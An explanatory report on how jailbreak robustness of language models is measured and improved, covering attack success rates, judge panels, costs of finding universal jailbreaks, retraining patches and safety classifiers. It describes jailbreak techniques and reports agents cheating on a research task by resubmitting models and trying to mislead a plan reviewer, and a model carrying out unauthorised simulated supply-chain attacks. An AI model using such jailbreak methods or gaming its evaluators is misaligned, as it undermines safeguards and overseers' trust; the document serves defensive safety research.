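| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 26 | 72 | 504 |

The model was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages made it easier to break again. With ten attempts allowed, jailbreak templates succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after DPO and 90% after reinforcement learning. Developers normally release the version from the last stage, which in this case was the least robust of the three.

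Reinforcement learning aimed at safety had mixed results on another small model, Qwen3 4B. After the training, the rewriting attack took 45 trillion operations, up from 31 trillion. But the search that uses the model's weights succeeded on 67% of requests, up from 36%.

Computation is a small part of what an attack requires. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the template attack on all 200 requests in an hour or less on one graphics processor. Attackers targeting a commercial service also spend their own time and risk losing their accounts, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

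The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its specialists take to jailbreak a model, which accounts for the time and ingenuity an attack requires. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. But the hours depend on the team's skill and the attacks it already knows, and a figure for one subject can be badly wrong for another. Davies, who described the institute's search for universal jailbreaks, says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects.

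These experts look for universal jailbreaks because a serious attack usually takes many steps. OpenAI expects a damaging cyberattack to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each of 100 exchanges has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards and a single block ends the attempt, the attacker finishes 0.003% of the time. Real attackers can retry a blocked step, but they make slow progress if they have to find a new jailbreak for each one. A measure based on single answers can therefore overstate the danger in cybersecurity, though it is more informative when one answer is harmful by itself.

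### How far to trust the judges

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers use language models to judge which attacks worked. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much the result depends on these judges. Franco tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. A quick automated scorer flagged apparent successes during each attack. Five models from different companies then judged the flagged answers, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

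In one group of attacks on Opus 4.8, only 15.5% of the flagged answers passed this check, so Franco reports a success rate of 7.7%. The quick scorer alone would have given about 49%.

The five judges also disagreed. Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20% of flagged answers harmful, while the other four labeled between 58% and 67% harmful. The number of votes required changed which model looked weakest. In the tests that all three models faced, if one vote had been enough to count an answer as harmful, attacks would have succeeded 10.4% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.9% against Fable 5.1. If Franco had required all five votes, the rates would have been 1.4% and 4.1%. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three at every threshold.

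Judges can also miss successes. Franco's panel saw only the answers that the quick scorer had flagged, so it couldn't catch any successes the scorer had missed. Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's confirmed answers and found that about a fifth began with a refusal or an educational framing. The model usually supplied the requested material anyway, for example as a list of manipulation tactics "to recognise". A judge that read only the opening would have counted these answers as refusals.

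Franco didn't check the answers by hand on a large scale, and acknowledges that the panel may have counted fluent answers with no practical use. The percentages are better evidence of large differences between models than of exactly how often any model gives usable help.

### The trained models on their own

Franco's results mostly measure safety training, because the tests didn't reproduce the filters and monitoring of a commercial service. An open model that doesn't refuse requests wrote the attacks, which fell into four groups. In tree search, it tried several versions of a prompt and developed the most promising ones. In iterative refinement, it rewrote a prompt after each refusal. In persuasion, it reframed the request once, without seeing any reply. The fourth group, static disguises, used fixed changes such as encodings and role-play templates.

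| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.5%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.0%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.8%) |
| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.0%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.4%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.6%) |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 902 of 15,652 (5.8%) | 426 of 15,652 (2.7%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.2%) |
| Iterative refinement | 333 of 4,346 (7.7%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.7%) | Not run |
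| Static disguises | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |

For tree search, the denominator is the number of whole searches, each of which can include many prompts. The figures for iterative refinement are less comparable because those tests covered only some subjects, and the subjects differed between the two models.

Static disguises now almost never work on these models, although in 2023 simple encodings alone got past GPT-4's safeguards on about a third of requests. Attacks that change the meaning or context of a request still work, and they tend to succeed early. In tree search, the first round produced more successes than any later round.

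Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and did worst overall. Persuasion worked on it 18 times as often as on Fable 5. Part of Fable 5's advantage came from empty replies, which it returned to 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Franco treats these as the model declining to engage, though a filter on the service would look the same from outside. When Franco counted only attempts that drew a non-empty reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates, 9.7% on Fable 5, 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Persuasion rates still differed, at 0.7% on Fable 5, 3.1% on Opus 4.8 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

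The comparison is seriously flawed because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, using a newer attacking model that may have been more persuasive. A better attacker can't easily explain all the results, because the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. Franco hasn't repeated the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker, and is confident in the direction of the overall change but not its size.

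The three models also have different weak points. Requests to develop software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either version of Fable. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A developer can therefore fix one weakness while another gets worse, and an overall score may not show either change.

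In OpenAI's own tests on severe biology prompts, the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to 99.8% for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. The decline from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol came with fewer mistaken refusals, as the share of harmless biology requests answered rose from 91.7% to 98.9%.

Astra looks much stronger than its predecessor against jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the trained model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But such comparisons can favour the newest model. For the fixed tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training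 data, which makes them a fairer test of whether the training generalises. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns. A model passes that test only if it gives no harmful help in any allowed attempt.

Other developers publish tests that are harder to compare with these. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model than the one FAR.AI tested, describes an internal set of single-turn jailbreak templates. A good score on such a test is weak evidence that a model resists attackers who adapt, since Opus 4.8 resisted nearly all of Franco's static disguises but failed against tree search.

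### Whole systems under expert attack

In its work with OpenAI, AISI tests the service with its other safeguards switched on. The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

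OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for them in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

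For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and the model seemed to keep its full ability while jailbroken. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. "Often within hours" is too vague to show whether GPT-5.6 was harder to break than GPT-5.5.

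OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0% in the first campaign and none after OpenAI made further changes. In the first campaign, the model's trained refusals did almost nothing to stop this attack, and most of the protection came from the layers around the model. In OpenAI's test of the trained model alone, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-5.5.

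Four private testing organisations attacked Astra with its safeguards in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to produce behaviour that the company's policies forbid without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. The organisations that had earlier tested GPT-5.6 could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, while the description of Astra's tests mentions only feedback on which stage blocked a request. If Astra's testers saw less, their failure to find a jailbreak is weaker evidence of progress.

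In September 2026, AISI published an evaluation in which Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These widely reported results concern the model's own misbehaviour, not jailbreaks, in which a user overcomes its refusals.

Gray Swan, which hosted the large 2025 contest, tested Astra against indirect prompt injection, in which an attack is hidden in outside material. Such attacks had worked very well in that contest, and their victim is usually the user. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests in the first half of 2026, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the test didn't measure how well Astra refuses a harmful request from its own user.

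### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models on the same terms. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components and built a toolkit that automatically recombines them. They ran several hundred thousand prompts on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and calculated how much someone using the toolkit would have to spend to find one.

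| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |

FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some were made of components from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

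These prices are for an attacker who does little more than run the toolkit. Expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and doesn't regard the absence of a jailbreak as proof that a model is secure. More powerful automated methods exist, including one AISI introduced in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

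People with less than $14,000 could still succeed. If successes came at random and cost $14,000 each on average, someone who spent $1,400 would have about a 10% chance of finding one.

Claude Fable 5's result is compatible with the 620 harmful answers Franco recorded from the same model, because a model can give many harmful answers without having a universal jailbreak that a simple search can find. Franco counted individual successes on a wide range of subjects, while FAR.AI looked for one technique that would work on most requests in a high-risk domain. In Franco's tree search, Fable 5 failed on only 0.6% of cybersecurity requests.

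### Why two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol disagree

AISI and FAR.AI reached opposite results on GPT-5.6 partly because their attackers differed. AISI used specialists who could think of new approaches, while FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known ones. Six hours of expert work were enough to jailbreak GPT-5.5. If the same were true of GPT-5.6, the expert would have to charge more than $2,300 an hour to cost as much as FAR.AI's $14,000 automated search. A skilled person may therefore be much cheaper than a long automated search.

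AISI also had unusual access. It could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and see the classifiers' labels in real time. An ordinary attacker sees only that the service has blocked a request, and has to guess which layer blocked it and why. OpenAI gives this access to find weaknesses faster, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need more hours than AISI did, though nobody has published how many more.

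The subject matter explains less of the difference, because FAR.AI also tested the cyber domain, where AISI found its jailbreaks. The tasks may matter more, because AISI's jailbreaks worked in long sessions in which the model looked for vulnerabilities and developed exploits. The two groups may also mean different things by "universal". OpenAI's private testers, for example, had to show only that an attack worked on several examples, which is a looser standard than FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold.

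AISI and FAR.AI probably tested different versions as well. AISI reported its jailbreaks in rounds before the launch on July 9, and OpenAI changed the system after each round. FAR.AI published its results on July 29, and if it tested the released service, it faced safeguards that OpenAI had already improved in response to AISI. Later tests are further complicated because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* introduced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while the July version stayed in use in some products under the same name.

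Together, the results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol resists people who recombine public jailbreaks but not experts who can watch its safeguards at work. Skilled criminals without inside access fall between these two groups, and neither test measures how long they would need to jailbreak it.

### Does the weakest model set the level of safety?

FAR.AI argues that the safety of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest model an attacker can reach. Someone refused by Claude Fable 5 will probably try another model, and finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs only $58. FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found belongs to a known type with an existing defence, often one a competitor already uses. It has published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on those defences, and governments could require that standard when they buy AI services.

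The argument is strongest for harmful knowledge that all the leading models share. If Grok 4.5 can give the same instructions as GPT-5.6 Sol, better safeguards on Sol mostly lead attackers to use Grok instead. Sol's safeguards still matter if it can do something the other models can't, such as complete a difficult step in a cyberattack. FAR.AI's prices measure how hard it is to get harmful answers, not how much those answers would help an attacker.

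The same reasoning applies to openly released models, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Strengthening the safeguards on the weakest commercial service would make little difference to a determined attacker who wants something an open model can do. It would make more difference for abilities that only commercial models have, and would also stop people who can't or won't run a large model themselves.

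## What happens when a developer retrains a model against a known jailbreak?

When testers report a jailbreak, as AISI did before the launch of GPT-5.6, the developer can often block it quickly by updating a classifier outside the model. Retraining the model takes longer, but it can also teach the model to refuse requests that resemble the reported jailbreak. How many of these requests the model learns to refuse depends heavily on the training examples, and retraining may cause it to lose other abilities.

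### From a report to a new model

A jailbreak report may come from a paid tester, an outside researcher or the developer's own monitoring. The developer first has to reproduce the jailbreak, which can take several tries. If a prompt works 30% of the time, as the successful prompts from the Best-of-N search did, a single try fails 70% of the time and ten tries all fail about 3% of the time.

A model trained on a single jailbreak prompt can learn just to recognise its wording, so the developer expands the prompt into many variants, usually by having another language model apply the same trick to other harmful requests. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this step along with the rest of the cycle. It runs attack generators on a large pool of harmful requests and keeps only the prompts that get a fully harmful answer from the model under repair.

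Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model to respond safely to attacks that have succeeded. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates a refusal, while in reinforcement learning it writes its own answers and a judge rewards the safe ones. With either method, the model can learn to refuse because of a harmless feature of the attack. If the correct response to every training prompt that mentions a film script is a refusal, the model may start refusing to help with film scripts, much as Claude v1.3 seemed to react to role-play itself.

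To prevent this, developers add harmless look-alikes, which keep the story or format of an attack but ask for something acceptable. Zheng and colleagues use them in a reward with two parts, S and C, each either 0 or 1:

reward for a harmful request = S

reward for a harmless look-alike = S × C

S is 1 if the answer is safe, and C is 1 if it fully does what the user asked. If harmful requests and harmless look-alikes are equally common, a model that refuses everything scores 0.5 on average, and so does a model that answers everything. A model can score higher only by telling the two kinds of request apart.

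Finally, the developer tests the new model on old attacks, harmless requests and general skills. Even if 100 independent attempts at the patched jailbreak all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker would need about 33 attempts on average to succeed.

### Teaching the model to ignore the disguise

Models usually refuse a harmful request when the user states it plainly. Consistency training teaches the model to respond the same way when the request is disguised. In the simplest version, the developer records the model's refusal of the plain request and fine-tunes the model to give that refusal to the disguised one. This version is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) because researchers first used it to stop hints about the answer from swaying models.

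Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that fixed answers encourage a model to memorise the surface of its training examples. Their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), uses two copies of the same model. The student sees the disguised request and writes an answer. The teacher, which stays frozen, sees the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. For each token, the training signal is

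log(student's probability, given the disguised request) − log(teacher's probability, given the plain request)

Both probabilities also depend on the tokens the student has already written. Averaged over the student's own answers, this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the RLHF objective, except that the two models now receive different prompts.

Suppose the student opens with "Sure", which has a probability of 60% under the student and 0.1% under the teacher. The signal is ln(600), or about 6.4, and training makes that opening much less likely. If the student opens with "Sorry", which has a probability of 30% under the student and 90% under the teacher, the signal is about −1.1 and training makes the refusal more likely.

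"On-policy" means the student keeps writing new answers as it learns. Some will start badly, so the training can cover the later tokens, which ordinary safety training tends to miss. But the teacher's predictions also depend on the bad opening, so it can teach the student to recover only if the teacher would recover from the same opening.

The researchers trained three small open models on just 100 harmful requests, each paired with a version disguised as role-play or an invented scenario. They then tested the models on 100 other requests with the same kinds of disguise. The attacks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time before training, 0% to 1% after OPCT, and 0% to 4% after BCT. The two methods therefore performed similarly on this test.

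The two methods performed differently on a harder test. For each trained model, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to attack it. They then gave each attacker up to 40 tries at each of 83 requests that it hadn't been trained on.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 95% | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

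BCT's perfect result on gpt-oss-20b means little, because the training largely broke the model. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 91% to 7%. After OPCT, it still scored 88%.

OPCT also seriously degraded some capabilities, despite the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. Qwen3 8B's score fell from 57% to 38% on graduate-level science questions and from 81% to 59% on mathematics. Qwen3 4B maintained its scores on both but fell from 84% to 68% on following precise instructions. Few developers would release a patch with losses this large. The training pairs also included no harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, so nothing in them discouraged the models from refusing ordinary role-play.

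The attacker had learned from examples of role-play and scenario prompts, so the results are better evidence about variations on those techniques than about completely different ones. Han and colleagues compared OPCT only with BCT in these tests, not with RLHF or DPO.

### A patch that failed its first check

A developer also has to choose which attacks to train on, which training method to use and how much ordinary material to mix in. Zheng and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, built ReSI to search combinations of these choices automatically. In each round, it attacks the current model and runs short trials, each pairing one source of attacks with one training method. It then runs full training with up to two of the best combinations. A new version passes only if it is safer than the current model and no more than three percentage points worse than the original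 at following instructions and answering harmless requests.

The paper compares the results of retraining Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that had already been through a round of patching, on attacks from three sources. The training method was the same for each source. A stronger model wrote critiques of how safe answers were, and Qwen learned to produce the critique and then a verdict of safe or unsafe. Attacks from a generator called JailbreakSkill worked best. After training on them, Qwen still failed on 16% of requests in H-CoT, an attack that hijacks a model's safety reasoning, compared with 30% for the other two sources.

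The researchers then expanded this recipe from 1,022 training examples to 4,092, half of them harmless. H-CoT's success rate rose to 26%, but the researchers had also changed the mix of data and the length of training, so the number of examples may not be the cause. The instruction-following score was 92%, compared with 98% for the original model, a six-point loss that was twice what the check allowed. The short trial had already shown a drop to 90%, but at that stage ReSI screened only for safety.

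The researchers continued training the failed version with reinforcement learning, using the S and C reward. Qwen wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the training made the higher-reward answers more likely. The researchers had already removed prompts for which all eight answers earned the same reward, because comparing those answers would teach the model nothing. After 20 steps, H-CoT succeeded on 4% of requests, and the instruction-following score had recovered to 96%, which was enough to pass. After 50 steps, H-CoT succeeded on 8%, so the researchers kept the 20-step version.

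These numbers come from very small tests. With 50 instruction-following prompts, the drop from 98% to 92% is only three prompts, and the recovery is two. The case shows how a patch can fail and then be fixed, but it doesn't precisely measure the loss in performance. The researchers also tested the final Qwen model on larger sets, except for H-CoT, which still had only 50 requests.

| Test | Original Qwen | After both rounds |
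|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 11.05% | 0.45% |
| HarmBench, attack success | 3.75% | 0% |
| H-CoT, attack success | 72% | 4% |
| X-Teaming, attack success | 80.5% | 17.0% |
| Harmless requests fully answered | 96.0% | 98.8% |
| Instruction-following prompts passed | 92.4% | 90.2% |

Qwen became much harder to jailbreak without refusing more harmless requests. Ministral 3 14B, another of the four models tested, also improved but lost more performance elsewhere. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 71.2% to 66.2%, and the share of harmless requests it fully answered fell from 96.0% to 93.2%.

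Zheng and colleagues caution that they ran each comparison only once. They also used some of the H-CoT, instruction-following and harmless requests to choose between versions, so the final scores on those tests may make the models look better than they are. ReSI stopped on all four models when no new version passed the checks, even though X-Teaming still worked on 17% to 43% of requests.

### How far does a patch reach?

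Retraining a model against a known jailbreak may stop the exact prompt that someone reported, the same technique used on other requests, or techniques that weren't in the training at all. Each is harder to achieve than the one before, and a developer can truthfully say it has fixed a jailbreak after stopping only the reported prompt.

Blocking an exact prompt offers little protection if attackers can reword it. OpenAI's November 2023 update to ChatGPT weakened most of the shared jailbreak prompts, but small wording changes made the most effective ones work far more often.

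Patches can work much better when attackers apply a familiar technique to new requests. Training Qwen3 8B on 100 examples cut the success rate of role-play and scenario attacks from 38% to 0% on requests the model hadn't seen. ReSI's results on WildJailbreak also involve familiar techniques and new requests, since the training and test requests came from separate parts of the same collection.

The best evidence on new techniques comes from X-Teaming, in which several models plan an attack and adapt it over a conversation of up to seven turns. ReSI didn't use X-Teaming to train the models or to choose between versions, but the attack's average success rate on the four models still fell from 86% to 31%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of four leading models tested for comparison, failed on 57% of the same requests. The repaired models had therefore learned something more general than the attacks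 they trained on, though an attacker with a new technique would still often succeed.

The effect of a patch also depends on the model, so a developer can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another. MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, did as well as ReSI against X-Teaming on Qwen. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, MAGIC lowered the attack success rate only from 98.7% to 97.5%, while ReSI lowered it to 37.7%.

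### Why a patch can wear off

After patching a jailbreak, developers keep training their models, often to improve skills unrelated to safety. This later training can severely weaken a model's refusals. In Yong and Bach's study, reasoning models began answering most plainly harmful requests after harmless training in mathematics and code.

Very little training can weaken a model's refusals. One affected model family was trained on only about 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle problems. Yong and Bach searched those problems for phrases the models often used to justify harmful answers, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", and found none. Checking the data for harmful content wouldn't have revealed the problem, so a developer has to test refusals again after any substantial training.

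Yong and Bach tested plain requests, not patched jailbreaks. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that Tülu 3 8B became easier to jailbreak in the later stages of its training, which is closer evidence on whether resistance to jailbreaks lasts. Both studies used open models, and a company that includes safety examples in every stage of training may find that its models lose much less resistance.

Yong and Bach restored one model's refusals by adding only 50 safety examples to its training, with no loss in its reasoning scores. But about 37% of the model's safe answers still followed reasoning in which it made excuses for the request. The training had made the model less likely to act on these excuses but hadn't removed them, and further training might make it more likely to act on them again.

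A developer can also protect earlier patches by replaying old safety examples alongside the new ones. In the last round of ReSI's training for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 1,680 of the 8,400 examples came from earlier safety training, and another 1,680 were general tasks included to preserve ordinary skills. As the developer patches more jailbreaks, it has to replay more examples in total or use fewer for each old jailbreak.

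A new ability can let users get around a patch even if the model still refuses the original jailbreak. GPT-4, for example, was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to requests encoded in Base64 because it could decode them. When a developer adds image or voice input, users can make a patched request in a form that the training examples didn't include. Tools also let people other than the user attack the model by hiding instructions in the web pages and emails it reads. Developers therefore need to retest old jailbreaks whenever a model gains a new kind of input or tool.

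### How much of the repair can developers automate?

People usually have to propose a training method, run it and check for side effects, often many times. Chen, Wen and Kirchner handed this work to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception and flattery.

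For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents shared their results but never saw the test questions. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and another instance of Claude checked their code for rule-breaking before each run.

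A separate program scored each method by how much of the remaining room for improvement it used:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model resisted 40% of attacks before training and 85% afterwards, the method closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean across several tests, so a method that brought no improvement on at least one test scored zero overall.

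In the jailbreak experiment, the agents had to protect Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, against added strings of text, role-play and reworded requests. They tried 152 methods, and the best closed 67% of the gap. Many combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the refusal direction, the internal pattern that someone with the weights can erase to turn off refusals. The best method also worked on attacks from a test the agents had never seen, and on a model 1.8 times as large.

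In a further experiment, agents that optimised for only one test produced repairs that didn't generalise. A developer with a single jailbreak report might therefore do better to train on other kinds of attack as well.

Instruction-following scores fell in all ten repairs. The jailbreak repair lowered them by between 9.5 and 12 points but still passed the study's safety check, which used only 200 instruction-following prompts and could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. ReSI's three-point limit would have ruled out this repair.

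Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which researchers had submitted one. But the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so the comparison is better evidence that automated search is cheap than that the agents have better ideas.

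A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the cheating attempts became a reported repair, but the researchers acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The experiment closest to a commercial repair used Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some safety training but lacked most of what Anthropic gives a released model. Sonnet could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It had to improve all ten behaviours at once, and the researchers rejected any version that became significantly worse on any of them or refused harmless requests more often.

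Sonnet made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, and its best solution used only about 2,400 examples. The repaired model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, which doesn't measure how well the model would hold up against expert attackers.

Anthropic says it didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them. The agents also need a test to improve against, so a person or another program still has to discover a new kind of jailbreak before the agents can work on a fix.

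## What do classifiers around the model add, and what do they block by mistake?

Retraining a model against one jailbreak may not stop the next, so developers also run safety classifiers around the model for the most serious risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. The classifiers stop most jailbreaks that get past the model's trained refusals, but they also block harmless requests, especially from people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as virologists and security testers.

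### Why trained refusals weren't enough

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on thousands of generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The model's safety training stopped only 14% of them, so 86% succeeded. Adding classifiers cut the success rate to less than 5%. The researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, so the 86% applies to strong attacks rather than typical attempts.

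When replayed, a sample of prompts from human attackers succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. A classifier on the input cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second one on the output cut it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers were low, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that even an unrestricted model often gave no harmful detail, but safety training still made surprisingly little difference.

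A classifier has only one task, so a developer can train it extensively on harmful material without making the chat model worse at mathematics. A classifier on the output can also catch a harmful answer whatever prompt produced it.

Developers want layers that make different mistakes, because an extra layer adds less protection when it misses the same requests as the others. If a disguised request has a 10% chance of passing each of three layers, and the failures are independent, it passes all three 0.1% of the time. If every request that passes one layer also passes the other two, the figure stays at 10%.

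Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, found that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested could be detected by at least one filter. They suggest that earlier studies, which attacked the model alone, may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. But a service that ran every filter would also block more harmless requests by mistake. If five filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they could block almost 5%.

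### What happens to a request

The arrangement varies between services, but a request to a well-protected one may pass through five stages.

1. An input check reads the prompt and can stop it before the model answers.
2. The model reads the prompt and may refuse because of its safety training.
3. If the model starts to answer, an output check scores the text as it appears. In the system that Sharma and colleagues built, the classifier estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. This saves users from waiting for a finished answer, but they may already have read the beginning of a bad one.
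4. If a check blocks the request, the service may pass it to a fallback model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hands blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which knows less about dangerous biology. An honest user still gets an answer, and an attacker gets only the help that a weaker model can give.
5. Staff or automated systems review the traffic later. They can investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and may notice a slow search for a jailbreak that looks innocent one prompt at a time.

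A good classifier can't make up for a fault in the service around it. During their tests, Sharma and colleagues received a report of an apparent universal jailbreak, but the service had kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the output classifier flagged the answer.

### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's method starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They fine-tune language models as classifiers on all these examples and on harmless questions from contractors. The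 harmless examples keep the classifier from blocking anything that mentions chemistry.

The first large test offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six.

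However, the classifiers in this test refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to release them. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, changed the thresholds and used a smaller model. The new version increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference of about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The thousands of hours of failed attacks were against the prototype, so they do not show how well the new version resists attacks.

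Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page on the same research, describes a week-long public test in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of Claude protected by the classifiers. The defense held for five days. In the last two days, four people got detailed answers to all eight of the test's questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Their task was easier because an automatic grader showed them when an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas the operator of a real service could respond to attacks.

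### A cheaper second generation

The first system checked requests and answers separately, so an answer could pass if it looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses but needed 50% more computation.

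Checking in two stages reduced the compute needed. A classifier that takes little compute reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. The protected model already produces activations as it writes. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives a score for how harmful the exchange looks. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate model would need about 8 billion. The probe passes on roughly 5.5% of traffic, and the two stages then decide together:

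final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × second classifier's score

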